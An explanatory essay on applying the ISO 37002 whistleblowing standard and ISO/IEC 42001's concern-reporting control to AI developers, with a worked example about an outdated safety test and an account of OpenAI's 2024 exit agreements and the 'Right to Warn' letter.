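
The whistleblowing management function is ISO's name for the person or team responsible for running the system. According to the standard, as quoted in Speeki's *Am I the right person to manage the whistleblowing programme?*, the function should have "direct, unrestricted and confidential access to top management and the governing body", as well as enough authority, independence and money to do its work. It should advise staff and report to the board on the system's performance, both on a schedule and whenever something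 urgent comes up.

If the organisation is large enough, one person should investigate the report and another should protect the reporter. The two jobs can conflict, since an investigator who spends weeks supporting a frightened reporter may lose the distance needed to judge the allegation, and one who decides the allegation was wrong may lose interest in the reporter's safety. Small organisations can give these tasks to people with other duties, provided this creates no conflict of interest. A lawyer whose main task is to defend the company in court would be a doubtful choice to protect a reporter who might sue it.

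Under clause 6, which covers planning, the organisation sets measurable objectives for the system and considers what could go wrong with it. PECB adds that the organisation should define how much confidentiality and protection it can offer. This is useful advice because a promise of complete secrecy may persuade someone to report facts that only three people could have known, which could identify them. A warning about this risk lets that person think about timing and wording, or take legal advice, before reporting.

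Clause 7 covers resources, skills, training and records. The organisation may need investigators, lawyers, other specialists and secure software, whether internal or external. ISO sets no minimum qualifications, so each organisation decides what competence the work needs, checks that its people have it and keeps evidence. According to Speeki, people who investigate reports or protect whistleblowers should also show qualities such as diplomacy, emotional intelligence and sound judgement, which are much harder to document than a training course. All personnel should learn how the system works, and leaders need separate training because someone with a concern may go to their own manager rather than to an official channel.

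Only people who need to know the reporter's identity should learn it, unless the reporter consents or a law compels disclosure. PECB explains that if a law compels disclosure, the organisation should warn the reporter beforehand and take steps to prevent harm. The organisation should also decide in advance how it will discipline anyone who breaches confidentiality. The clause's provisions on records and data protection also apply to the names of accused people and witnesses.

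Good records can also serve as evidence in court. A log of who received the report, and when, could settle whether the employer knew about it before punishing the reporter.

### Handling a report: clause 8

Clause 8 sets out the operating procedure in four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. According to Speeki, the organisation should complete each step without undue delay, document it and give the reporter feedback.

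Suppose a contractor who tests models for an AI developer notices that a manager has deleted three failed results from a report. Executives will use the report to decide on a release in ten days.

**Receiving.** People should have several ways to report, and ISO accepts reports made orally, in writing or through software. Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards* and Speeki both state that at least one channel should lead to someone outside the normal management hierarchy. Otherwise the contractor might have to report the deletion to the manager who made it. The channel also has to be open to people who are not employees, such as contractors, whom ISO's definition covers. An internal website that contractors cannot open would shut them out.

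The recipient then records and acknowledges the report. Speeki gives a target of three working days, which seems to be its own figure, since it says the standard refers only to avoiding undue delay and to a reasonable time frame. Unlike the standard, the European Union's whistleblower directive sets fixed legal deadlines.

Commentators disagree about how the standard treats anonymous reports. Speeki lists them among the kinds that a system should accommodate. Andrew Samuels told EQS that the standard sets out the options and leaves the choice to each organisation. His account is probably more reliable, because he represented Britain's standards body in the drafting. Vandekerckhove argued that a company that refuses anonymous reports will get some anyway and would be unwise to discard good information.

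**Assessing.** The organisation assesses both the alleged wrongdoing and the danger to the reporter. Its assessment of the wrongdoing begins with triage, which ISO defines as sorting a report by category and priority, taking any preliminary measures and assigning the report to someone. When sorting reports, the organisation can consider how likely the harm is and how severe it would be for staff, the organisation and others.

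Whistlelink's *Directrices para la evaluación de las denuncias de irregularidades* (2023) offers a checklist for this stage. It does not cite ISO 37002, but it follows the same approach of ranking reports by likelihood and impact. Several of its questions apply directly to the contractor's report:

- Is there an immediate risk to health and safety?
- Does the organisation need to stop or suspend an activity at once?
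- Must someone secure evidence before it disappears?
- Did the reporter see the facts first-hand or hear about them from others?
- Has anyone reported the same thing before?
- Should the organisation refer the matter to the police or a regulator?

The report is urgent because the contractor saw the deletion directly, the release is ten days away and someone could overwrite the missing results. A sensible first response would be to copy the test records that day and ask whether the release should wait. Whoever does the triage therefore needs access to someone who has the power to delay the release.

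Whistlelink's list also includes questions about the risk to the organisation's reputation, the likelihood of media interest and the chance that someone will report the matter outside the organisation. ISO's definition of triage also mentions reputational damage. A company has good reason to prepare for bad publicity, but if it ranks cases by potential embarrassment, it could handle a minor scandal about an executive before an obscure technical danger. Scoring harm to people separately would make that harder to do unnoticed.

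Under clause 8.3.2, the organisation assesses the danger to the reporter separately. Speeki recommends doing this for every report, covering how likely the reporter's identity is to come out, whether anyone has already threatened or harmed them, and which protective measures would fit. The contractor is vulnerable because few people could have seen the deletion and the accused manager may decide whether to renew the contract. The company could have another executive make the renewal decision and have the investigator request records from several projects at once, so that the request does not point to one person. It should do both before the manager learns of the report.

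**Addressing.** ISO defines an investigation as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for establishing facts. Speeki adds that investigators should have written terms of reference, suitable qualifications and no conflicts of interest, and that the organisation should consider using outside investigators if it cannot guarantee impartiality internally. ISO classes an investigation as internal even when an outside firm conducts it on the organisation's behalf. That label is right because the organisation usually chooses the firm, pays it and decides what it may examine.

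The organisation continues to support the reporter during the investigation. PECB describes emotional, financial, legal and reputational support. The aim is for reporters to have the same job and professional standing as if they had stayed silent. If they suffer harm anyway, the organisation should address it, and PECB mentions an apology and compensation. This is well beyond what most American employees could expect without going to court. What reporters receive in practice depends on what the company promises, since the standard gives them no right to enforce any of it.

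PECB also praises financial rewards for whistleblowers, but does not clearly attribute the idea to the standard. It dismisses the worry that rewards attract false reports, arguing that organisations pay only once a report has proved true. This condition does discourage people from making up reports, but it does less to discourage speculative ones, because someone who sends ten weak reports is still paid if one proves true.

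Clause 8.4.4 covers protection for the subjects of a report, such as the accused manager in the example. Speeki explains that the organisation should presume them innocent until the investigation ends and treat them fairly throughout. The manager might explain that the three results came from faulty runs, which the team had properly repeated. An investigator who hears this on the second day and finds the repeated runs in the records can clear the manager before any rumour spreads.

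Whistlelink lists suspending the accused as a possible preliminary measure. Suspension can prevent interference with evidence, but colleagues may take it as a sign of guilt. In this case the company could instead protect the evidence by removing the manager's ability to edit test records for two weeks. Another clause covers protection for others in the case, such as the engineer who ran the original tests and must now give evidence about their own boss.

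**Concluding.** The organisation formally closes the case, records its findings and decides what to change, which may include disciplining someone. Even if the manager deleted the results in good faith, the company might need a rule that nobody may remove a failed test without a written reason. Whistlelink recommends telling the reporter the decision and, where possible, the reasons for it. "Where possible" is a fair qualification because the reasons may include private facts about the manager. But if the contractor hears only that the case is closed, they can't tell whether anyone looked at the missing results.

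Protection should continue after the case closes, and Speeki includes monitoring of protective measures in this step. A manager with a grudge can wait until the next performance review or contract renewal to retaliate. A company that checks on the reporter after six months and again after a year is more likely to notice.

### Measuring and improving: clauses 9 and 10

An organisation that follows clause 9 measures how well its system works. The indicators that Speeki takes from the standard include the number of reports, the time taken to acknowledge and close them, the share that investigators upheld and the share that led to corrective action. They also include staff surveys on whether people know about the system and trust it, and records of what happened to reporters' jobs.

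The number of reports is the easiest of these to count and to misread. In a passage that Speeki quotes, the standard describes it as "not always a true reflection of the level of wrongdoing occurring". A company with no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them. Many reports may indicate widespread misconduct or a healthy habit of speaking up. Survey answers help to distinguish these possibilities. If most employees say they would not feel safe using the hotline, a lack of reports is a bad sign.

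The share of reports that investigators uphold is also ambiguous, because a low share might mean that staff send in weak reports or that investigators dismiss strong ones. A reviewer would have to reopen a sample of rejected cases to find out which.

Reporters' later employment is the most direct indicator of retaliation. Suppose that 20 people at a company made reports last year and five have since left, while one in ten of their colleagues left over the same period. At that rate, two of the 20 would have left, so the company should find out why three more did. With numbers this small the difference could be due to chance, and some of the five may have left for better jobs. Interviewing them would help establish their reasons. The figures leave out anonymous reporters, because the company cannot track the employment of people it cannot identify.

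Clause 9 also recommends internal audits at planned intervals and a periodic review by top management. Speeki argues that internal audit is not enough, because auditors are employees and may answer to the people whose conduct the system is meant to expose. It recommends an independent assessment, a service it sells. Its concern about employees is sound, but it also applies, less strongly, to an outside assessor that hopes to be rehired.

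When an audit finds a fault, clause 10 calls for corrective action, which ISO defines as removing the cause and preventing a recurrence. If triage took 20 days when the policy allowed five, the organisation has to find out why, not just apologise to the reporter. The cause might be that only one person could open the inbox and that person was on holiday.

### Whether internal systems work

The best-known evidence comes from the accounting scholars Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed more than a million hotline reports from listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less in settlements. Samuels repeated the figures in circulation to EQS and credited them to George Washington University's business school: 6.9 per cent fewer material lawsuits, 20.4 per cent less in settlements and a 2.8 per cent higher return on assets.

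Samuels overstated these results by describing them as the average for organisations with effective whistleblowing systems. The companies that Stubben and Welch studied all had hotlines, so the study compared heavier use with lighter use and cannot show what a company gains by setting up a system. It was also published in 2020, a year before ISO 37002, so it did not test the standard.

The link may not be causal either. A company whose managers listen to staff and fix problems will probably receive more reports and attract fewer lawsuits, even if the hotline contributes little. Still, the result is evidence against the common fear among executives that encouraging reports creates legal trouble. If that were the main effect, companies that received more reports should have faced more lawsuits.

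The size of the financial benefit is unclear, because a 2.8 per cent rise in return on assets could mean a slight increase, say from 5 to 5.14 per cent, or a very large one, from 5 to 7.8 per cent. The smaller reading is much more plausible. For safety, a bigger limitation is that the outcomes studied were lawsuits, settlements and profits, which do not show whether reporters kept their jobs or whether anyone prevented an accident.

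Samuels also argued that reports from people are more accurate than automated fraud detection, where he put false alarms as high as 99.96 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would contain four real cases. The comparison unfairly favours whistleblowing, because Samuels compared an extreme figure for software with an unspecified "fairly high" rate of confirmed reports. The two methods also differ in coverage, since software can scan every transaction while a person reports only what they happen to notice.

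Vandekerckhove argued that getting more people to report does not by itself improve a business, because employees lose motivation and the wrongdoing grows if nobody handles the reports well. This is a reasonable criticism of any study that relies on the number of reports, since two companies could each receive 200 a year and one might investigate them all while the other investigates none.

The main objection to ISO 37002 is that a company can have every document it recommends and still punish people who report. A promise of anonymity, for example, may do little to protect a whistleblower if the accused has authority over the staff who could keep the whistleblower's identity secret. In 2018, British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays more than £600,000 for using the bank's security team to try to identify an anonymous whistleblower who, PECB recounts, had accused him of improper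 recruitment.

Supporters of the standard can point to its safeguards against this situation. Under the standard, the whistleblowing function should have its own route to the board, which should oversee the system. ISO's definition of detrimental conduct also covers attempts to unmask a reporter, even if they fail. These safeguards would help if the board were willing to confront its chief executive, but they would do little at a company whose founder controls the board. The penalty in the Barclays case came from regulators using legal powers that an ISO guideline cannot provide.

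An assessor who reads only policies and procedures will find it hard to detect retaliation. They would also need to speak to people who have reported concerns, including those who have since left, and compare their pay, ratings and departures with those of similar colleagues. A company that uses the indicators in clause 9 should already have much of this information. But in Speeki's account, the results go to management and the board, so the employees deciding whether to trust the system may never see them.

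## Applying the standard to an AI developer

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, contains a short provision on raising concerns. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition.

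### Control A.3.3

An annex of ISO/IEC 42001 lists dozens of "controls", which are measures that change a risk. Under control A.3.3, a company sets up a process for reporting "concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system" at any point in the system's life cycle. A concern need not involve harm or a broken rule, so the control covers more than the "wrongdoing" in ISO 37002. Because it applies throughout the life cycle, it also covers unreleased models still in training.

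A second annex gives guidance on each control. For A.3.3, it recommends that the process:

- offer confidentiality, anonymity or both;
- be open to employees and contractors, and that the company promote it to them;
- have qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve concerns;
- allow those staff to escalate a concern to management in good time;
- protect both the people who report and the people who investigate from reprisals;
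- produce a response within an appropriate time.

The company may use an existing channel, such as a general ethics hotline. The guidance ends with a recommendation to "further consider ISO 37002", which is A.3.3's only link to that longer standard.

*What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) explains that a company seeking the certificate must align its management system with clauses 4 to 10. A.3.3 is in the annex, not in those clauses, but clause 6 requires the company to compare its own controls with the annex and write a "statement of applicability". In this statement, the company lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may leave a control out if, for example, its risk assessment found no need for it, or no law or other outside rule requires it.

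A frontier developer would struggle to justify leaving out A.3.3, since its own staff are often the first to see a danger. It is more likely to adopt a minimal version of the process. The company must consider the guidance, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, it does not have to document or justify which parts it ignores. It could therefore show an auditor a general complaints inbox and disregard ISO 37002 without recording that it had. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "light on detail", which is a fair description of A.3.3.

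Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. An employee can learn little about whistleblowing from a certificate without also seeing the statement of applicability and the scope. A company chooses its own scope, and could include a commercial product while excluding the team that trains the next model. It has to share its list of necessary controls with interested parties only "as appropriate", so it largely decides who sees the list.

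In March 2026 CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changing the text. The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) required the standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard by September 2026. The standard remains voluntary for companies.

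Adoption also does not mean that a certified developer complies with the European Union's AI Act. Under EU law, authorities presume that a company following a "harmonised" standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. This is a separate step from CEN's approval. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with how an organisation works, while the act deals with the safety of individual AI systems.

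### An example: the outdated test

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday 20 March. One of its safety tests measures how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's safety policy says it must test the version it intends to release and delay the release if the score is above 50. The safety report gives a score of 38.

On 11 March, an engineer in the five-person testing team notices that her colleagues ran the test on a version of the model saved on 16 February. The company has since trained the model for three more weeks. The safety report does not mention this, so readers will assume that the score applies to the model they are about to use.

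Her concern has two parts. The omission from the report is a matter of fact. It breaches company policy, which ISO 37002 counts as wrongdoing, and conflicts with ISO/IEC 42001's guidance that technical documentation should be accurate and up to date. Her fear that the newer version is more dangerous is a judgement. ISO recognises that a single whistleblowing report can include matters that fall outside the whistleblowing system, and recommends deciding in advance which other process will handle them. Here the company should keep the two parts together, because an ordinary product review might not look at the possible danger until after the release.

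**Receiving.** The engineer writes to the whistleblowing function through a channel outside the management hierarchy, because her manager signed the safety report. She gives the identifiers of both versions and the location of the test log, and separates what she saw from what she suspects. An external hotline could also take the report, but an operator who doesn't know what a model version is might summarize it incorrectly. A form that accepts attachments would reduce that risk.

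The function acknowledges her report the same day. If it had taken the three working days that Speeki suggests as a target, she would have heard nothing until Monday 16 March, four days before the release.

**Assessing.** On Thursday the function triages the report. The log makes it almost certain that the safety report omits the version. Nobody knows whether the extra training pushed the score above 50, but the harm could be extreme if it did. The urgency depends partly on the kind of release, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

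The checklist in Whistlelink's *Guidance for Assessing Reports of Wrongdoings* (2023) includes questions about whether the company needs to suspend an activity at once and whether an investigation would disrupt the business. The answers can conflict here, and the checklist gives no rule for weighing them. The decision is easy here because the company can repeat the test in two days without moving the release date. The function asks the executive who approves releases to withhold approval until the new score arrives.

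It also assesses the danger to the engineer. Only five people normally read that log, and on Tuesday she asked a colleague which version the team had tested, so her manager will probably guess that she made the report.

**Addressing.** A tester from another team repeats the test over the weekend. Finding out why the report left out the version will take longer, and the investigator should have no stake in the launch. That rules out the manager, and the head of product too if a bonus depends on the release date. ISO's guidance, *Internal investigations of organizations*, lists independence, confidentiality, competence and impartiality among its principles. An internal auditor working with an engineer from another team could meet all of them. The manager should be able to respond and, as StoneTurn's *Anatomy of a Whistleblowing Investigation* recommends, to have someone assist him.

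To shield the engineer, the executive orders a version check on every test in the safety report without mentioning a complaint. The engineer keeps her duties and her access to the logs. The executive doesn't move her off the release, even to protect her, because ISO lists a change in duties as an example of harm to a whistleblower. Someone outside her management chain reviews her next performance rating, which may affect how many shares she receives.

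She gets feedback at each stage. On Thursday she learns that her report is urgent and that the release depends on a new test. On Monday she learns the new score. The function can share it with her because she already has access to test results. A contractor might not have that access.

**Concluding.** The new score is 41, so the company releases the model on time with a corrected safety report. In April the investigator finds that the manager copied the figure from an early draft and did not intend to mislead anyone. The engineer was right about the report, although the danger she feared did not arise. She still counts as a whistleblower under ISO 37002 because her belief was reasonable. If the score had been 55, the company would have had to postpone the release or break its own policy.

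From now on, every test result must include the identifier of the version tested. Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must also find out whether similar faults exist elsewhere, so the company checks the safety reports for its earlier models. StoneTurn suggests turning closed cases into anonymised training material. In a company this small, colleagues would recognise the people involved, so the company should ask the engineer and the manager first.

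### Disagreements about probability

A second test settled the engineer's concern, but many concerns about AI have no such test. Suppose instead that the new score is 47, and she argues that the true score is higher because the testers gave the model too few attempts at each task. She puts the chance that the true score is above 50 at one in five, while her manager puts it at one in fifty. Neither of them has hidden anything, and the company has followed its policy.

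ISO 37002 does not set a level of probability at which a risky decision becomes wrongdoing, or give a method for settling a dispute between two competent people. Control A.3.3 makes the concern easier to raise, because the person reporting it does not have to call it wrongdoing, but it does not help the company decide who is right.

A developer could decide in advance what probability of serious harm would make it delay a release, then ask both sides to write down their estimates and reasons. It could at least use these estimates later to check whether one side was consistently too worried or too relaxed.

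Even a one-in-fifty chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon is enough to justify two more days of testing. Long delays are harder to justify by a small chance of catastrophe, because an engineer can always imagine one, and a company that delayed each time would never release anything.

### Small teams and scarce expertise

The investigator must be competent and independent, but these requirements often conflict at an AI developer. The people best able to judge a test are usually those who designed it, and the report may be about them or their close colleagues. Outside experts may work for a rival or hope to be hired by the developer. ISO 37002 sets no minimum qualifications for investigators, so it does not help a company choose between an expert with a conflict of interest and an independent person who cannot understand the evidence.

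Splitting the report into separate questions helps because only one of them, whether the extra training made the model more dangerous, needs a specialist. An auditor with no knowledge of biology can compare two version identifiers. The company could sign confidentiality terms with one or two outside specialists in advance, since finding a suitable person and agreeing terms after a report arrives could take longer than the nine days the engineer had.

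In a team of five, anonymity would not hide the engineer for long. Almost every detail in her report points to her, and an investigator cannot remove those details without removing the evidence. The guidance on A.3.3 gives anonymous and confidential reporting as an example of effective protection against reprisals, but such reporting would protect her very little.

Security records may identify her too, since a manager could ask the security team who opened the test log. The whistleblowing function should be able to block such searches while a case is open, and to check afterwards whether anyone tried one. It should also plan for colleagues to work out who she is. Monitoring her pay, duties and ratings would still protect her after they do.

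### Release dates

Two months may be a reasonable time to handle a report of fraud, but anything over nine days is too late for the engineer. ISO 37002 has no faster track for a case with a deadline, and it does not oblige the company to postpone the reported activity.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer, because its guidance recommends setting requirements that a system must meet before release, which can include passing tests and getting management sign-off. Resolving safety reports is not among the examples, but a company could add it. If a report about a safety test is rated urgent at triage, the company could prohibit anyone from approving the release until a named person outside the product team has answered the report in writing.

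Executives may worry that such a rule would let one employee hold up a valuable release. A time limit would address most of that concern. If the named person has five working days to answer, a weak report would delay the release by a week at most, and often not at all, because many reports will arrive more than a week before the planned date. Release should not be automatic when the time runs out, because the company could then release the model simply by not answering. The decision could pass to the board instead.

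Some of the most serious concerns are about models with no scheduled release. A company may use a new model internally for months, for example to write code or run experiments. A rule that applies only at release would not cover these cases, so the company also needs someone with the power to pause training or restrict internal use.

### Reports about executives

Suppose the manager told the chief executive about the outdated test, and the chief executive told him to leave it out of the report. Everyone who would normally handle the case works for one of the people it concerns.

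Under ISO 37002, the whistleblowing function should have direct access to the board. The guidance for control A.3.3 mentions escalation to management but not to the board, so a company that followed only this guidance could send a report about the chief executive to the chief executive. This is the strongest practical reason for a certified developer to use ISO 37002 as well.

Boards that take whistleblowing seriously often assign it to their audit committee, according to Speeki. Members of these committees tend to know accounting but may be unable to judge whether a three-week-old test result matters. They would have to ask an expert, and the company's own experts report to the chief executive. A committee with its own budget for technical advice could avoid relying on them.

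If the chief executive also controlled the board, the engineer would probably have to go to a regulator and rely on the law for protection.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator could have made the same discovery. Suppose the developer gave an independent testing organisation access to the February version, and it learned only from the published safety report that the company had released a later one.

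The evaluator's staff would count as whistleblowers under ISO 37002. The guidance on A.3.3 is narrower and mentions only "employed and contracted persons", which may exclude an evaluator working without payment under an informal arrangement. Another control in ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.3, calls for giving interested parties a way to report a system's adverse impacts. The evaluator could use that channel, but it is better suited to reporting harm from a product than to reporting a misleading sentence in a safety report.

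Evaluators face a different kind of retaliation than employees do. The developer cannot dismiss them, but it can decline to invite them to test its next model. ISO counts the denial of services as harm and accepts that organisations as well as people can be victims. An evaluator that lost access because of a report would therefore fall within the definition. Proving the reason would be very difficult, because developers normally choose who may test each new model separately and can cite cost, security or a change of plan.

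A written access agreement between the developer and the evaluator could reduce the problem. ISO/IEC 42001 already calls for companies to allocate responsibilities between themselves and third parties, and the agreement could do this for safety concerns. It could name a board member whom the evaluator may contact, state what the evaluator may publish if nobody responds, and require the developer to give written reasons if it ends the relationship within a year of a report. The evaluator would need to negotiate these terms before testing starts, when it knows least about what it will find and may be reluctant to seem difficult.

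## 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Many former employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were not free to criticise the company, even though they no longer answered to its managers. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused, or later broke the promise, could lose equity that had already vested. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach.

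### How the agreements worked

OpenAI was a private company, and its staff held "units" in a related company. To keep their vested units after leaving, they had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. In the version that OpenAI (2024) was using that spring, leavers also agreed:

- not to make disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date and no exception for true statements;
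- to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family;
- to treat the company's practices, procedures and even "philosophies" as confidential unless its chief operating officer consented in writing;
- to give up existing legal claims, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed;
- to take any dispute to private arbitration.

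If a departing employee broke these promises, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. In return for signing, employees received only the equity they had already earned.

Departing employees had seven days to sign the release. In a follow-up article, Vox quoted one OpenAI representative insisting on that deadline when an employee asked for another week, and a second warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A departing employee with no lawyer could not have known that the company would extend the deadline when challenged, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that it did.

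One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept units worth a great deal on paper, with no obvious way to sell them.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's terms were. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Someone who drafts employment agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but objected to the seven-day deadline and to expanding a release of claims into a secret lifelong ban on criticism.

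A court might have refused to enforce parts of the agreement, but few departing employees would have risked their savings to test this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable (cited in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

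### What Kokotajlo risked and what OpenAI withdrew

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasts of AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman agreed but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished, Kokotajlo put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. Sayidali and colleagues give the figure as nearly $2 million. Both figures are estimates because the units had no open market. He was prepared to lose all of it, and Piper's first article described the money as already gone. OpenAI later stated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he seems to have expected to lose the money but not actually lost it.

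Altman apologised on 18 May and wrote that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Vox then published company documents that are hard to reconcile with the apology. They included incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023, which gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. He may not have read the papers closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew. The company's conduct after it noticed the problem is harder to excuse. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it noticed in February, yet Piper obtained exit documents dated as late as 29 April that still contained the old terms.

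On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses, and to drop those clauses from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover people whose non-disparagement terms were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly describes a "majority" of past employees as free to speak.

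Mowshowitz found several gaps in this. The letter might not bind OpenAI legally, since the company had not signed new agreements with anyone. OpenAI also claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially put at zero, and it had not promised that critics could join tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that the company did not expect this to change. Senators later asked OpenAI to commit to "removing any other provisions" that could penalise people for speaking, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In its reply, the company repeated that it would not cancel vested equity.

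### Two accounts of Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in the same month that Kokotajlo resigned. Aschenbrenner had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He gave his side on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had written a memo about what he saw as the company's terrible cybersecurity, and had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign after it fired Altman.

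Aschenbrenner said on the podcast that he had shared the memo with board members, and that OpenAI told him this was why it had fired him rather than just warning him. The company had accused him of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a planning document about future safety and security measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment.

OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information. In July 2024 a spokesperson told the New York Times that the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

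Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a real complaint about an employee sharing a document and still punish the employee more harshly for embarrassing management in front of the board. In a retaliation case, American courts would apply the contributing-factor test to these mixed motives, but only after the employee showed that the report was legally protected. Poor security at a privately held company did not obviously break any law, so Aschenbrenner might have had no claim under California's section 1102.5 even if his account is entirely accurate.

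He would fare better under ISO 37002, under which the board is a proper recipient for such a memo and punishing someone for sending it there would be detrimental conduct.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the Washington Post revealed that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter dated 1 July to the SEC's chair, sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. Their case rested on Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding reports to the SEC. They objected that:

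- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations;
- staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret;
- staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The complaint covered several kinds of employment and severance agreements, and the spring 2024 release supports some of its objections better than others. One paragraph expressly allows departing employees to give information to any state or federal agency. This weakens the first two objections, although a departing employee would have had to notice the paragraph and trust that it overrode the requirement for written consent elsewhere in the document.

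The financial waiver is a clearer problem. The OpenAI release let departing employees take part in a government investigation, but they gave up "any further monetary or other recovery from OpenAI" for doing so. OpenAI could argue that the waiver did not cover SEC awards, which come from a government fund. But an employee with a week to sign would probably have thought that signing meant giving up the award.

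The SEC has since fined the retailer Foot Locker over a similar clause, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The company's separation agreements let former staff help with SEC investigations but barred them from receiving whistleblower awards. Foot Locker settled, so no court ruled on whether the clause was legal, but the case shows that the SEC regards such a waiver as a violation even when people remain free to report.

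In August 2024, Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since the start of 2023 and how often employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. No SEC action against OpenAI over its agreements had become public by December 2026. The SEC often closes investigations without announcing them, so it may or may not have looked into the complaint. OpenAI said publicly that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

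### The four principles

On 4 June 2024, between the Vox articles and the SEC complaint, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

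The signatories argued that developers know much about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said employees could disclose these dangers, but confidentiality agreements stopped them, and ordinary whistleblower laws covered reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks came from legal activity. They therefore asked companies to commit to four principles.

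The first principle would end agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks, and would stop companies from punishing such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" would cover excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their vested equity. The principle does not cover unvested equity, so an employee could still lose several years' worth of shares. It also does not protect criticism of the company about pay or copyright.

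Under the second principle, a company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. "Verifiably" means that employees should be able to check for themselves that nobody can trace their reports. OpenAI already had what a spokesperson called an anonymous integrity hotline. A company hotline would meet the principle only if people could confirm its anonymity and if their reports could also reach the outside bodies.

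Under the third principle, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise risks with the same recipients or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. An engineer would not have to exhaust internal procedures before writing an article arguing that her employer tests its models too hastily, but she could not publish the training method.

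The fourth principle goes further and would bar a company from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accept that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that people should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they want staff to remain free to go to the public. They evidently did not think OpenAI's hotline was adequate, so on their view its employees could have gone to a journalist at once.

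### Going public when other routes fail

The exit agreements are good evidence for the fourth principle. The equity provision had existed since 2019. Departing employees had objected to it, at least one through a lawyer, and the company changed its tactics but kept pressuring them. Six days after Piper's first article, OpenAI dropped most of it. The example is limited because the documents revealed contract terms, not dangerous technology, and readers needed no expertise to see what was wrong with them.

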